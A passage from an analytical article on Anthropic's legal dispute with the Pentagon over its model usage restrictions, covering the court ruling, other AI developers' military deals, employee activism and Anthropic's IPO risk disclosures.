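Her point doesn't depend on agreeing with Anthropic. Suppose a future developer has religious objections to abortion and trains its model not to advise military clinics about it. Under the majority's reading of section 4713, that developer is manipulating the product to deny one of its functions. The next Defense Secretary might threaten to exclude the developer from every contractor's Pentagon work unless it retrained the model. This may be why Anthropic's supporters in the D.C. Circuit were so varied, including the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute, Catholic theologians, and retired military officers.

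The Pentagon's defenders can reply that the Secretary must still find the exclusion necessary for national security, which would be difficult in the clinic's case, and that a court can review the finding. They can add that Katsas did not rely on the refusal alone in the *Anthropic* opinion. He also cited occasions when Claude had declined government users' requests, and a dispute over its use in a real operation. Those facts make the government's case stronger than a disagreement over terms alone would have. But nearly every commercial model sometimes declines a request, so a Secretary who wanted similar evidence against another developer would probably find some. Henderson's worry seems justified when judges are as deferential as this panel.

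The department's need for suppliers also limits its use of the power, regardless of what courts decide. If it uses the power too freely, fewer companies will be willing to sell to it. The trade associations predicted that technology firms would "rationally recalculate" whether government work was worth the risk.

### Has it frightened other developers?

So far, no large developer seems to have made that calculation and left. Google expanded its military work within weeks of the brief and told its staff that it "proudly" worked with the armed forces, according to Fortune's May report. Any chilling effect from the designation is more likely to appear in the terms companies accept than in a decision not to sell.

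The timing makes even this hard to establish. Hegseth told Amodei on February 24, before any designation, that no other vendor had raised concerns like Anthropic's. If that was true, Anthropic's rivals were already willing to accept his terms, probably because they wanted the business. OpenAI's later behaviour is also hard to explain by fear alone. It publicly told the government that Anthropic should not be designated, and negotiated tighter surveillance terms three days after Hegseth's post.

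The designation is more likely to have influenced Google, which signed two months later on what appear to be looser terms than OpenAI's. Fortune noted that Google could now argue that refusing the language would bring "significant legal and business risks", and Anthropic's treatment made that argument much more persuasive. Google might have accepted the same terms anyway, since it had competitors on the classified networks by then and therefore less bargaining power.

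In February, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review. Nobody seems to have punished it for withdrawing. A developer that declines a particular project gives the Pentagon no general rule to object to, so companies may come to prefer declining individual projects to publishing a written ban. The public would then know less about what companies refuse, and the military would find it harder to plan.

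Employees have been more outspoken than their employers. More than 560 people at Google signed an open letter asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to reject classified military work, and published it hours before news broke of the company's classified deal with the Pentagon, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. Staff from OpenAI and Google also supported Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, though only in their personal capacities. The court listed fifteen briefs supporting Anthropic and one supporting the government, but no rival developer filed any of the fifteen in its own name. Trade associations spoke for the industry instead, perhaps because Anthropic's rivals were cautious or because they were gaining from its exclusion.

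Developers have other reasons to stay on good terms with the administration. In early May, when the White House was preparing safety tests for powerful models, the labs were cooperating partly "to avoid more draconian steps", according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). A month later the Commerce Department restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company had to disable them for all its customers until the government lifted the restrictions. The designation never forced Anthropic to withdraw a product from the whole market. No public evidence connects the export restrictions to the dispute over usage policies.

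### Anthropic's growth and its share offering

Anthropic has prospered since the dispute began, which makes its punishment less likely to deter other developers. Early in the dispute, when investors valued the company at $380 billion, an observer called the dispute "a nightmare situation for Anthropic" in Fortune's *Can Anthropic's CFO sell Wall Street on an AI firm*. By the start of June the valuation was $965 billion, according to an Associated Press story carried by Audacy, and annualised revenue had more than tripled since February, to $47 billion.

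These figures show that an AI company can refuse the Pentagon without being ruined. They don't show what the refusal cost Anthropic, because nobody knows how fast the company would have grown otherwise. Lin's injunction also protected it from the broadest measures for much of this time. Demand for AI was rising so quickly that even a loss of several billion dollars could have gone unnoticed in the total.

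On October 26, Anthropic published the prospectus for its initial public offering, which provides a useful check on its prediction in court of "multiple billions of dollars" in losses in 2026. Anthropic wrote that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions" from Trump's order and the designation, according to *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Business Standard. It also warned of "significant reputational harm" however the lawsuits end. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported that customers might delay purchases, decide against them or demand extra protection in their contracts.

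Such warnings are weak evidence of actual harm. Companies list every risk they can think of because investors may sue over one they omit, and Anthropic spent about 94 of its filing's roughly 300 pages on risks. The News International's *Anthropic warns government pressure could hurt customer ties ahead of IPO* (2026) noted that government contractors, such as SpaceX, often include such warnings. The word "may" suggests that the large losses had not occurred by October, because a company that knew of material losses would take a serious legal risk by describing them to investors as only a possibility.

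Anthropic could afford to refuse because the Pentagon was a small customer and many businesses wanted Claude. Few other suppliers are in that position. A start-up that earned half its revenue from military contractors could lose that revenue within months of a designation, and might not survive the half-year that Anthropic waited for its first final ruling. Such a company would probably accept the Pentagon's terms without arguing publicly, so this chilling effect would be very hard to detect.
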